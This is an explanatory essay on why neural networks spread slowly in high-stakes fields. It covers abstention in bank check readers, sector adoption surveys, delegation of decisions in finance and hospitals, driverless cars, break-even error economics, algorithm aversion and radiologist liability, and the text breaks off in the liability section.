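# Neural networks where a single error is costly: why adoption is slow, and whether error detection and abstention can help

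## What is a costly single error, and what can a network do instead of answering?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Businesses, hospitals and carmakers use these programs to choose advertisements, filter spam, read X-rays, steer vehicles and assess loan applications. The harm an error can do varies widely across these uses. A poorly chosen advertisement does almost no harm, but if a car's vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die. For uses where a single error can do serious harm, engineers have long considered having the system estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and decline to answer when that likelihood is too high. A person then takes the case, or the system does something cautious.

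*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the U.S. National Academies, defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. "High-stakes" is a broader term that also covers large financial losses.

### How a network learns

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network that recognizes handwritten digits and is small enough to serve as an example. Its input is a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with a number for the brightness of each pixel. Seven layers of arithmetic turn those numbers into one score per possible character, and the character with the best score is the answer. The arithmetic depends on about 60,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the answers are useless until the network is trained.

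Training needs examples with the right answer attached, in this case 60,000 images of digits. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a number, small for a good output and large for a bad one. The training program works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It shifts every parameter a little in the helpful direction and goes on to the next example. LeNet-5 went through its 60,000 digits twenty times. What the procedure pushes down is an average:

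average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

where m is the number of examples and L₁ is the loss on the first of them.

Accuracy on the training examples is a poor guide to later performance, so developers keep a separate test set out of training. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.35% of its training digits and 0.95% of 10,000 test digits. When LeCun and colleagues added randomly distorted copies to the training set, the test error fell to about 0.8%, or 82 digits, and they printed all 82. Some are ambiguous, but a person can easily read several others, which were written in styles that were rare in the training set.

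An error rate of 0.8% doesn't show that pattern or how large each mistake is. It counts every wrong digit equally, but on a bank check a wrong digit in the thousands matters much more than one in the cents.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

A use is throughput-driven when the system makes many low-stakes decisions and its average performance matters more than any single error. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives web advertising, media recommendations and spam filtering as examples. Operators of such services can train on billions of data points and compare rival versions on live traffic over millions or billions of clicks. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count even the loss of an important email as a safety issue, because any harm to the recipient is delayed and hypothetical. That seems debatable for an email from a hospital, but it fits most of what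 a spam filter handles.

Safety engineers start by listing the ways a system could hurt someone. They estimate how severe and how frequent each harm would be, and change the design until the risk falls below a level that society tolerates. This approach can make fatal accidents very rare. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, so a person could expect to fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Machine learning researchers have worked to a different standard. The National Academies committee compared the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common target for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, described this as the difference between average-case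 and worst-case accuracy. A worst-case standard still allows some risk, since no system is free of it, but a designer cannot use a million safe pedestrian crossings to offset one death.

A low average loss does not guarantee that a network is safe. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the training examples may come from conditions unlike those in which the network is used. Even when the conditions match, the training data contain few or no examples of rare situations, so the network's output in those situations depends on assumptions in its design rather than on data.

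Many high-stakes systems also make too few decisions for their observed error rate to settle near the long-run average. A network with a true error rate of 1% will make close to 10,000 errors in a million decisions, and its operator can plan for them. Over 20 surgical patients, the same network will probably make no errors, but there is an 18% chance of at least one, and one error in 20 is five times the expected rate.

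Varshney and Alemzadeh add that the uses with the most serious errors also tend to have the most uncertainty. An advertising system has billions of clicks to learn from, while a surgical robot may have only a collection of elementary suturing gestures, all performed by well-trained surgeons, which leaves out much of what happens in a real operation.

### Advice and delegated decisions

The damage from a wrong output also depends on who acts on it. Varshney worked on a model at IBM that predicted which employees would resign within six months, so that the company could offer some of them a raise. The model only gave advice, so a wrong prediction could not change anyone's pay unless people acted on it. A delegated decision takes effect without a person approving it first, as when a filter removes a message or a car applies its brakes.

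A system that only gives advice can also do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the software company Epic meant to warn physicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Physicians can still disregard a warning, or order a test when no warning comes. If an organization lets the system make the decision, any check on that decision has to be part of the system.

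### The bank check reader

Banks faced this choice in the 1990s. Clerks spent a lot of time verifying the amount on each check, but a machine that misread an amount would move the wrong sum between accounts. LeCun and colleagues built a check reader around LeNet-5.

The program first looks for regions of the check that might contain the amount in figures and cuts each region into pieces of ink that might be characters. LeNet-5 scores every piece against 95 printable characters and one extra class for ink that forms no proper character. A later stage discards any sequence that cannot be a sum of money. Each remaining reading has a penalty that adds up the uncertainty from all the earlier stages, and the program picks the reading with the lowest penalty.

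The lowest penalty may be the lowest by a hair, so the system also needs a measure of confidence. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, a conference paper of 1997, obtained one by comparing the best reading with all the valid readings together:

confidence = e^(−penalty of the best reading) / sum of e^(−penalty) over all valid readings

Suppose two readings of a check remain, $45.00 with a penalty of 1.0 and $46.00 with a penalty of 1.2. The confidence in $45.00 is then about 55%. If the penalty for $46.00 were 6.0, the confidence would be above 99%. When the confidence falls below a preset threshold, the machine rejects the check and a human operator reads it.

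This arrangement has all the parts of the remedy. When the system rejects a check, it abstains, which means it declines to give an output so that a person or another system can handle the case. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. The confidence calculation is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a network's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and raises an alarm when an error is likely. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, which here is to hand the check to a clerk.

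The bank considered an automatic reader worth using once it could read 50% of checks with less than 1% error, leaving the rest to clerks. LeCun and colleagues write this as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. The 1997 paper reports exactly those figures on a natural mixture of business and personal checks, with many of the personal checks handwritten. The 1998 paper adds a test on 646 machine-printed business checks, where the new system did much better than its predecessor. The two right-hand columns of the table are calculated from the others.

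| Test | Read correctly | Rejected | Misread | Coverage | Error rate on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed business and personal checks | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% | about 2.0% |
| Machine-printed business checks, new system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 83% | about 1.2% |
| The same business checks, earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 69% | about 1.4% |

The error rate on accepted cases, or selective risk in the technical literature, is the share of misread checks among those the machine decided by itself. It is easy to confuse with the share of all checks that the machine accepted and misread. On the mixed checks, the error rate on accepted cases is about twice that share, because the machine accepted only about half of the checks.

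The better system misread 1% of business checks, the same rate as the old one. The bank benefited because the system could read more checks itself, leaving clerks to read 17 in a hundred instead of 31. But 1% of the 646 checks in the sample is only about six, so the true error rate could easily be half or double that.

NCR, a maker of banking machines, built the system into its check readers, and banks in the United States began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues put the volume at millions of checks per month in their introduction but millions per day in their abstract. On either figure, the network was a commercial success even though it gave no answer for almost half of the checks in an ordinary mix.

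### What a rejection can get wrong

A missed error is a wrong output that the monitor lets through, such as the misread 1%. A false alarm is a correct output that the monitor flags, so a clerk reads the check and gets the amount the machine had already found. The published results count all rejected checks together, so they don't show how much of the clerks' remaining work was unnecessary.

The quality of the monitor can matter more than that of the network. LeCun and colleagues remark that in many applications rejection performance is more significant than the raw error rate. In one experiment, they replaced the last layer of an earlier digit reader, LeNet-4, with other methods. The raw error rate stayed the same, but the modified versions had to reject fewer digits to bring the error down to 0.5%. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues,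 1989) had already reported both numbers, with 1% error on ZIP code digits from the Postal Service when about 9% were rejected.

A network's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A check reader can use a confidence threshold without calibrated scores, as long as it gives lower scores to the checks it is likely to misread than to the others. The bank can find a suitable threshold by testing the reader on checks whose amounts it knows. Calibration becomes important when someone wants to weigh the stated chance of an error against the harm it would do.

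All of this assumes that new cases resemble the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. LeCun and colleagues found an example while preparing their set of handwritten digits. The US standards institute NIST had issued a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high-school students, and the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognize. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sets so that their results would not depend on which group had written which set.

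A bank cannot reshuffle its future customers in this way. If the handwriting changes, the confidence scores may become unreliable along with the readings, because both come from the same training. Many systems treat a case as doubtful when it lies close to the border between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that where the training data contained nothing similar, the position of that border is close to a guess, so they would send any case with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever its score.

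Check reading also suited abstention because a check can wait an hour for a clerk. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that when decisions take milliseconds, no person can step in, and the only workable fallback resembles the dead man's switch on a train, which brings the operation to a reasonable stop. Dietterich's committee had a gentler fallback in mind for cars, which would slow down and take more pictures when uncertainty is high. A bank can also usually correct a misread amount once a customer complains, whereas an error that kills a patient can't be undone.

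The check reader shows that abstention can make an imperfect network worth using, but in that trade people had time to take over and most mistakes could be reversed. In medicine, driving and much of finance, people have less time and mistakes are harder to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that adoption is slower where errors are costly, and the New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report of March 2026, likewise says that the difficulty of safety-critical uses has sharply limited what machine learning has achieved. If they are right, the next question is whether abstention can speed adoption in these fields, or whether adoption is slow for reasons that no confidence threshold would remove.

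## Do high-stakes fields adopt neural networks more slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from the products companies build with it, and both from diffusion, the slower process in which people and organizations change how they work to use those products. They argue that in safety-critical uses, diffusion runs decades behind invention. Part of their evidence is an earlier review, written with two colleagues, of about fifty tools that predict what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to inform a decision about that person. Most of the tools used regression, a statistical technique much older than modern neural networks, on a few hand-picked inputs. None used a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

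Most surveys don't find that hospitals and banks lag behind shops and advertising agencies in using neural networks. Surveys come closer to answering this question than a list of fifty tools, which can show which methods people trust with serious decisions but not how widely each field uses neural networks.

### Adoption rates by sector

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In the survey that closed on May 3, 2026, 19.8% of all firms said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

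AI adoption is higher in finance than in retail, the opposite of what we would expect if costly errors held whole sectors back. A bad loan costs a bank the money it lent, while a poor product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares five large industries at the end of 2025 and likewise puts finance near the top, at about 30%, just behind professional services such as law, accounting and engineering, at about 33%. Adoption also grew fastest in finance, where the rate rose by 127% in the year to September 2025.

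Health care comes behind both in Allen's comparison. He attributes part of the gap to the official categories, which count drug companies as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services. But health care is still ahead of the economy as a whole. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied built on the Census data, gives 21.9% for health care and social assistance in the same spring survey that found 19.8% for all firms. (The consultancy dates each survey by the period it asks about, which ends two weeks before the Bureau stops collecting answers, so this one appears under April 19.) By early October the rates were 27.6% for health care and social assistance and 24.6% for all firms.

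The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) puts the standard error of the sector rates at about 1 to 3 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points in a single survey means little. But health care was above the national rate in all 26 surveys from November 2025 to November 2026. That is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the surveys aren't fully independent, because many of the same businesses answer again every twelve weeks. Averaged over twelve weeks, health care's lead fell from 2.9 points in the first surveys in the series to 1.8 in those of July to October 2026. Within the sector, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

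The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses the Census data to rank national sectors by AI use. Transportation is near the bottom, with agriculture and construction, and education is near the top, with information, professional services and finance. AI use seems to be higher in sectors where more of the work happens at a desk. Trucking errors can kill people, but that risk doesn't explain why shops use AI less than insurance companies do.

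### What counts as using AI

These rates depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the national rate rose from about 10% to about 18%. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services. Presumably many manufacturers were using AI in the office but not on the production line.

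The wording changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that an executive order had led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first survey with the new wording, the health care rate fell by three points to 24.6%, while the national rate barely changed. The drop may be due to confusion over the new term or to chance. In the next survey, the two rates were almost equal, at 25.3% for health care and 25.0% nationally.

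Survey results depend as much on who responds as on how the question is worded. The Bureau draws on about 1.2 million businesses and gives each one equal weight, so a dental practice with three employees counts as much as a chain of forty hospitals. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues are using, and about a tenth of respondents say so. Other surveys count workers, or weight firms by number of employees, and produce much higher adoption figures.

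| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

All three figures come from Allen, who thinks most of the difference comes from the samples and what each survey counts. Large firms use AI the most and employ the most people, so surveys that give them more weight report more use. Finance's ranking does not depend on this weighting. In the survey of individuals, 63% of finance workers used generative AI for their jobs, the highest share of the five industries.

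None of these questions covers what the AI is used for. A hospital whose press office drafts a newsletter with a chatbot answers yes, and so does a bank whose model rejects loan applicants without human review. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on a longer set of questions, gives some idea of how firms use AI. Of the firms that used it, 57% did so in three business functions or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing. Two thirds of AI-using firms used it only to help workers with tasks they were already doing. A sector can therefore have a high adoption rate without using neural networks for any decision that could hurt someone.

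"AI" is also a broader category than "neural network". The Bureau's examples included machine learning in general, much of which does not use neural networks. This distinction used to matter a lot in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), its survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of uses. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. Transformers made up 10%. This agrees with the pattern in Narayanan and Kapoor's list, though British finance had moved well past regression.

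### How much finance delegates

The British survey is more useful here than the American ones because the regulators asked about decisions. In 2024, 118 firms described their AI use cases, meaning the separate jobs they used AI for. Decision-making was automated to some degree in 55% of the use cases. The regulators classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed to involve a person when a case is critical or ambiguous. The bank check reader worked in a similar way, with a clerk taking the doubtful checks. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

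The firms also rated how much each use mattered to them, based on the money or customers involved and its effect on important decisions. They rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. The most common use was improving internal processes, reported by 41% of respondents, followed by cybersecurity and fraud detection. Among insurers, 95% used AI, the highest rate of any group. The lowest rate, 57%, was in a group that includes exchanges and payment companies, whose failures can stop other firms from doing business. The 118 firms were spread over six groups, so the ranking is based on few answers from each.

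The regulators repeated the survey in 2026 with 196 firms. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Generative AI made up 56% of the reported systems. Two years earlier, foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind generative AI, made up 17% of use cases, so the share of neural networks has probably risen sharply. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the questions and the mix of respondents changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the firms that took part.

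Delegation had not kept pace. The new survey asked about agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions toward a goal, and 105 firms answered that part. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results, in which a firm could appear in several rows:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
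| Act with some independence, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% in 2026 is about two of 105 firms, whereas the 2% in 2024 was a share of use cases, so the matching figures don't show that nothing changed. A firm with one autonomous agent and two hundred that only give advice would count toward the 2026 figure.

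The 46% is easy to overlook, but an agent that acts within fixed rules may well be making a delegated decision, even though people have limited it beforehand. Firms were much more reluctant where an error would directly move money or affect a customer. No more than 9% had agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, or expected to within the next year. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

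Finance does use neural networks for some important work. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of those the firms rated highly material. The biggest users were, if anything, more willing to apply AI where it mattered, though they mostly kept a person between its output and any action.

Many firms also lack the means to monitor a system that acts alone. Almost all had a written AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, which a system for detecting errors in operation would need. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems. Only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

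### Notes and diagnoses in the same hospitals

Hospitals offer a cleaner comparison, because one organization, with the same budget and lawyers, can adopt two kinds of tool at different speeds. An ambient note-taking tool records the conversation between physician and patient and drafts the entry for the medical record, which the physician corrects and signs. An error can still do harm, for instance if the physician misses a wrong dose in the draft, but the physician is the person best placed to notice it, having just taken part in the conversation.

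*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 American health systems, which are groups of hospitals and clinics under common management, in the fall of 2024. All 43 were at least working on introducing ambient note-taking, and 53% reported high success with AI for clinical documentation. About 90% used AI for medical imaging in at least part of the organization, but few reported much success using AI for diagnosis. For tools that estimate a patient's risk, such as warnings of sepsis, 38% reported high success.

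The hospitals had bought both note-taking and diagnostic tools. The note-taking tools were newer, but they caught on faster and satisfied more of the hospitals that bought them. Part of the reason may be that a good note saves a physician time the same evening, while the benefit of a slightly better diagnosis is spread over many patients. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to this and how much to the consequences of errors.

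Physicians also report using AI more for documentation than for diagnosis. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of physicians said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. About 21% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and about 12% used it for help with diagnosis, hardly more than the year before.

By mid-2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 authorized medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. This count doesn't show how widely the devices are used, because a device can stay on the list even if no hospital uses it. Nearly all of the listed devices advise a clinician, for example by moving a suspicious scan to the front of the radiologist's queue. A well-known exception is a system that the FDA authorized in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of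 the retina, without a specialist reading the images.

### From the first demonstrations to driverless taxis

Driving has the longest gap between a working demonstration and a service people can buy. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van along a road using camera images. In 1995 he and a colleague crossed the United States in a car that steered itself about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and in October 2020 the project's successor, Waymo, opened a paid driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area.

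That is 31 years after ALVINN and 11 years after Google's project began. The shorter figure is probably fairer, because the networks and computers of 1989 could not have handled city traffic, however cautiously they were used. Even 11 years is a long time for a company with Google's money. In late 2025 Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, but its roughly 2,500 vehicles in service were still fewer than one in 100,000 of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States.

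Automatic emergency braking, which delegates a much narrower decision, spread through the same industry in far less time. It applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make it standard in the United States, and by the end of 2023 they had put it in nearly all their new passenger vehicles. A mistake can cause a crash, but the system acts rarely and only for a second or two, and the driver is responsible for everything else. Waymo's software has to be right, or fail safely, for the whole trip.

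### Fast uptake and slow delegation

People who doubt that AI diffuses slowly can cite high adoption figures. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. That is about twice the Census rate for the same month, and it appears to rest on spending data from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are not a random sample of businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

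The same executives used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They accept that people can get access to a chatbot very quickly, but they don't count that as diffusion until the work itself changes. By that definition, diffusion can be slow even with a 69% adoption rate.

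Finance and health care are not behind the rest of the economy in using AI, and finance is well ahead, so the claim that safety-critical fields adopt neural networks slowly needs to be narrower. Within each field, systems that advise a person are much more widely used than systems that make consequential decisions on their own. Delegation alone doesn't explain this gap, because companies were early to adopt spam filters and advertising systems, which make billions of decisions on their own. Systems that advise on serious matters have also spread, such as imaging tools in hospitals. Networks that decide alone across a broad range of situations where one error is expensive or deadly remain rare.

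EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a December press release from the consultancy, offers some evidence against this. Of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed, 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents initiated financial transactions at 21% of the organizations and signed and executed contracts at 19%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 9% ceiling in British finance, but the respondents come from many industries, and a "material business decision" can be much smaller than a trade by an investment bank. The answers may also be biased, since executives may want to appear advanced to a consultancy and banks may want to appear careful to their regulator. The true level of delegation could lie anywhere between the British and EY figures, and it may be rising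 fast.

In the EY survey, only 6% of the organizations (around a hundred) said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of those, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. EY warns that this is only a correlation. An organization that had already decided to let its agents handle money would have good reason to build the monitoring first.

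## Why does the cost of one error hold adoption back?

Letting a network decide alone saves an organization the cost of paying a person to do it, but the organization has to cover the cost of the network's mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the network saves per decision, how often it is wrong and how much an error costs.

### A break-even error rate

Let v be the value of the human work that one automated decision saves, L the average cost of an error, and e the network's error rate. Each automated decision saves v and costs e × L on average, so automating every case pays only if

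e < v / L

Two invented cases show how the cost of an error limits the error rate at which a network is worth using. In the first, letting a network choose an advertisement saves one cent of staff time, and a bad choice loses five cents of revenue. The network brings a net gain if its error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. In the second, letting a network read a scan saves $20 of a radiologist's time, but a missed disease costs $200,000, so the break-even rate is 20 / 200,000, or 1 in 10,000. With a 1% error rate, 10,000 automated advertisements would bring a net gain of $95, while 10,000 automated scans would bring a net loss of $19.8 million.

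This is unfair to the network, because radiologists miss things too. If h is the person's error rate, a human decision costs v + h × L and an automated one costs e × L. Automation then pays if

e − h < v / L

Errors count against automation only to the extent that the network makes more of them than the person it would replace. If radiologists miss 2% of diseases on these scans, the network can miss up to 2.01% before automation loses money. If the network misses only 1%, each automated scan is worth $2,020, nearly all of it from avoided errors. A high cost of error therefore favors automation when the network is clearly more accurate than the person.

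Where errors are expensive, the decision to adopt a network depends on small differences in error rates. These are hard to measure, so a buyer may not know that the network is better. Misjudging its error rate by one percentage point loses an advertiser a twentieth of a cent per advertisement, but it loses a hospital $2,000 per scan, a hundred times what the hospital saves in labor.

The formula also helps explain why automatic emergency braking spread faster than driverless taxis. Emergency braking acts only when the driver has failed to react, and in those moments the driver's error rate is close to 100%. A driverless taxi has to compete with human drivers over the whole trip, most of which they handle well. A system that can pass difficult cases to a person also has an advantage, because it has to beat the break-even rate only on the cases it keeps.

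### What an average cost leaves out

Multiplying e by L makes one large loss equivalent to many small ones with the same total. That is reasonable for misread checks, which a bank can correct, but not for a death or a loss that bankrupts the company. Suppose a company with $10 million in capital automates a decision that saves $100 each time, and an error would do $50 million of damage. The break-even rate is 1 error in 500,000 decisions. A network that errs once in a million decisions has half that error rate, so it saves money on average. But over 100,000 decisions the company has an almost 10% chance of an error it can't survive, so its directors might sensibly refuse to use the network.

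Early on, the company could pay only about $10 million of the damage, and the victims would bear the rest. Owners who counted only their own loss would accept an error rate of 1 in 100,000, five times the rate that makes sense when the victims' losses are counted too. When outsiders bear part of the loss, as a pedestrian does when a car hits her, the company has a reason to automate too early. It also has a reason to automate too late, because it can't charge all the people whose lives a safer car would save.

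Software errors also come in batches. A thousand radiologists whose mistakes are independent might miss about 100 tumors a year between them, and the total would fall between 80 and 120 in nearly every year. A single network used in all their hospitals could have the same long-run average if it missed no tumors in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. Hardly anyone would consider the two equally safe. The shared network's one advantage is that engineers can correct a fault everywhere once they find it.

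### How people react when a machine errs

So far the formula has used the same L for people and machines. But if customers, voters or juries punish a machine's error k times as heavily as a person's, and the labor saved is small compared with the cost of an error, the machine's error rate has to be roughly 1/k of a person's to break even. Psychologists have not measured k for any real product, but several experiments suggest it is above one.

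Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of what people do after they see a formula make mistakes. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and predicted how successful real business students had been. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and learned how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

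The model did better than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90 to 97% larger when ranking American states by airline passengers. People who had seen how the model performed were still less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet participants who saw both were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the person. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the aversion to it remained in all four studies that allowed the comparison, though in one it could have been due to chance.

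The experiments mostly involved small bets on a simple statistical model, and nobody could get hurt, so they are limited evidence about hospitals. They also show that people turn against machines even when an error costs a dollar, so aversion alone cannot explain why advertisers delegate decisions to machines and hospitals don't. Visibility may be part of the explanation, because a crash makes the news but nobody sees the better advertisement that a network failed to choose.

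Users' control over an algorithm's output also seems to affect adoption. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Passengers in a driverless taxi have no such control, unlike physicians who can edit a draft note.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three preregistered studies. In the first, 1,745 people stated the minimum level of safety they would require before riding in a driverless car or with a human driver from a ride-sharing company. Only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Yet the RAND Corporation had estimated that allowing such cars on the road, instead of waiting for near-perfect ones, would save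 hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

Most respondents thought they drove much more safely than average. The median answer was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants about this common illusion. Those participants lowered their rating of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and required less safety from a human driver, but the safety they required from a driverless car did not change significantly. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human stranger to be safer than 68%.

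In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent found a larger gap with a less direct method. They interviewed 1,048 people in South Korea and China, asking half about ordinary cars and half about self-driving ones, so no one had to compare the two. Each person rated a list of risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". Liu and colleagues then calculated how much rarer an accident had to be with self-driving cars for the same share of people to accept it.

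| Type of accident | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 times rarer | 3.5 times rarer |
| Injury | 4.0 times rarer | 2.4 times rarer |
| Death | 5.5 times rarer | 4.7 times rarer |

If the extra demand on machines grew with the severity of the harm, high-stakes uses would be held back by both the harm itself and the stricter demand. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the Korean figures rise with severity but the Chinese ones dip for injuries. The ratio is well above one even for damage as minor as a dented bumper.

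What people say they would accept may not predict what they will do. South Korea's road death rate was about eight times what half of the Korean participants would accept from ordinary cars, yet Koreans still drive. Shariff and colleagues warn that their participants' answers concern hypothetical cars, and anecdotes suggest that nervous passengers relax quickly once inside a real one. The reaction to a single accident may be a bigger commercial danger. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, including a woman killed by an Uber test car in Arizona, and no other death drew comparable attention.

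### Jurors and the radiologist

If a radiologist misses something that AI software flagged, a lawyer can cite the software's output in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults a written account of a malpractice case. The radiologist in the case had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts varied in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

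According to a summary by AZmed, which sells software for reading X-rays, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Bernstein said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all.

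When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who found the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that records its monitor's false-alarm rate may therefore protect its staff from liability as well as inform them. Without that record, any alarm a clinician overrides could be used as evidence against them.

In 2026, the same team tested whether jurors are less likely to blame a radiologist who reads a scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the design, in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged another case of a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty when he had read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of him, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after seeing that result. But the second reading takes time, which would use up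 some or all of the $20 that automation was supposed to save. Real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with one another, so the size of these effects in court is unknown.

### Who is liable, and what insurers will cover

In the United States, a physician who signs a report remains responsible for it whether or not software helped. Patients can sue for malpractice if the care fell below the standard expected of a competent physician. They can also sue the software's maker, but courts have decided few such cases, so a hospital buying a diagnostic tool can't be sure how a court would divide the blame.

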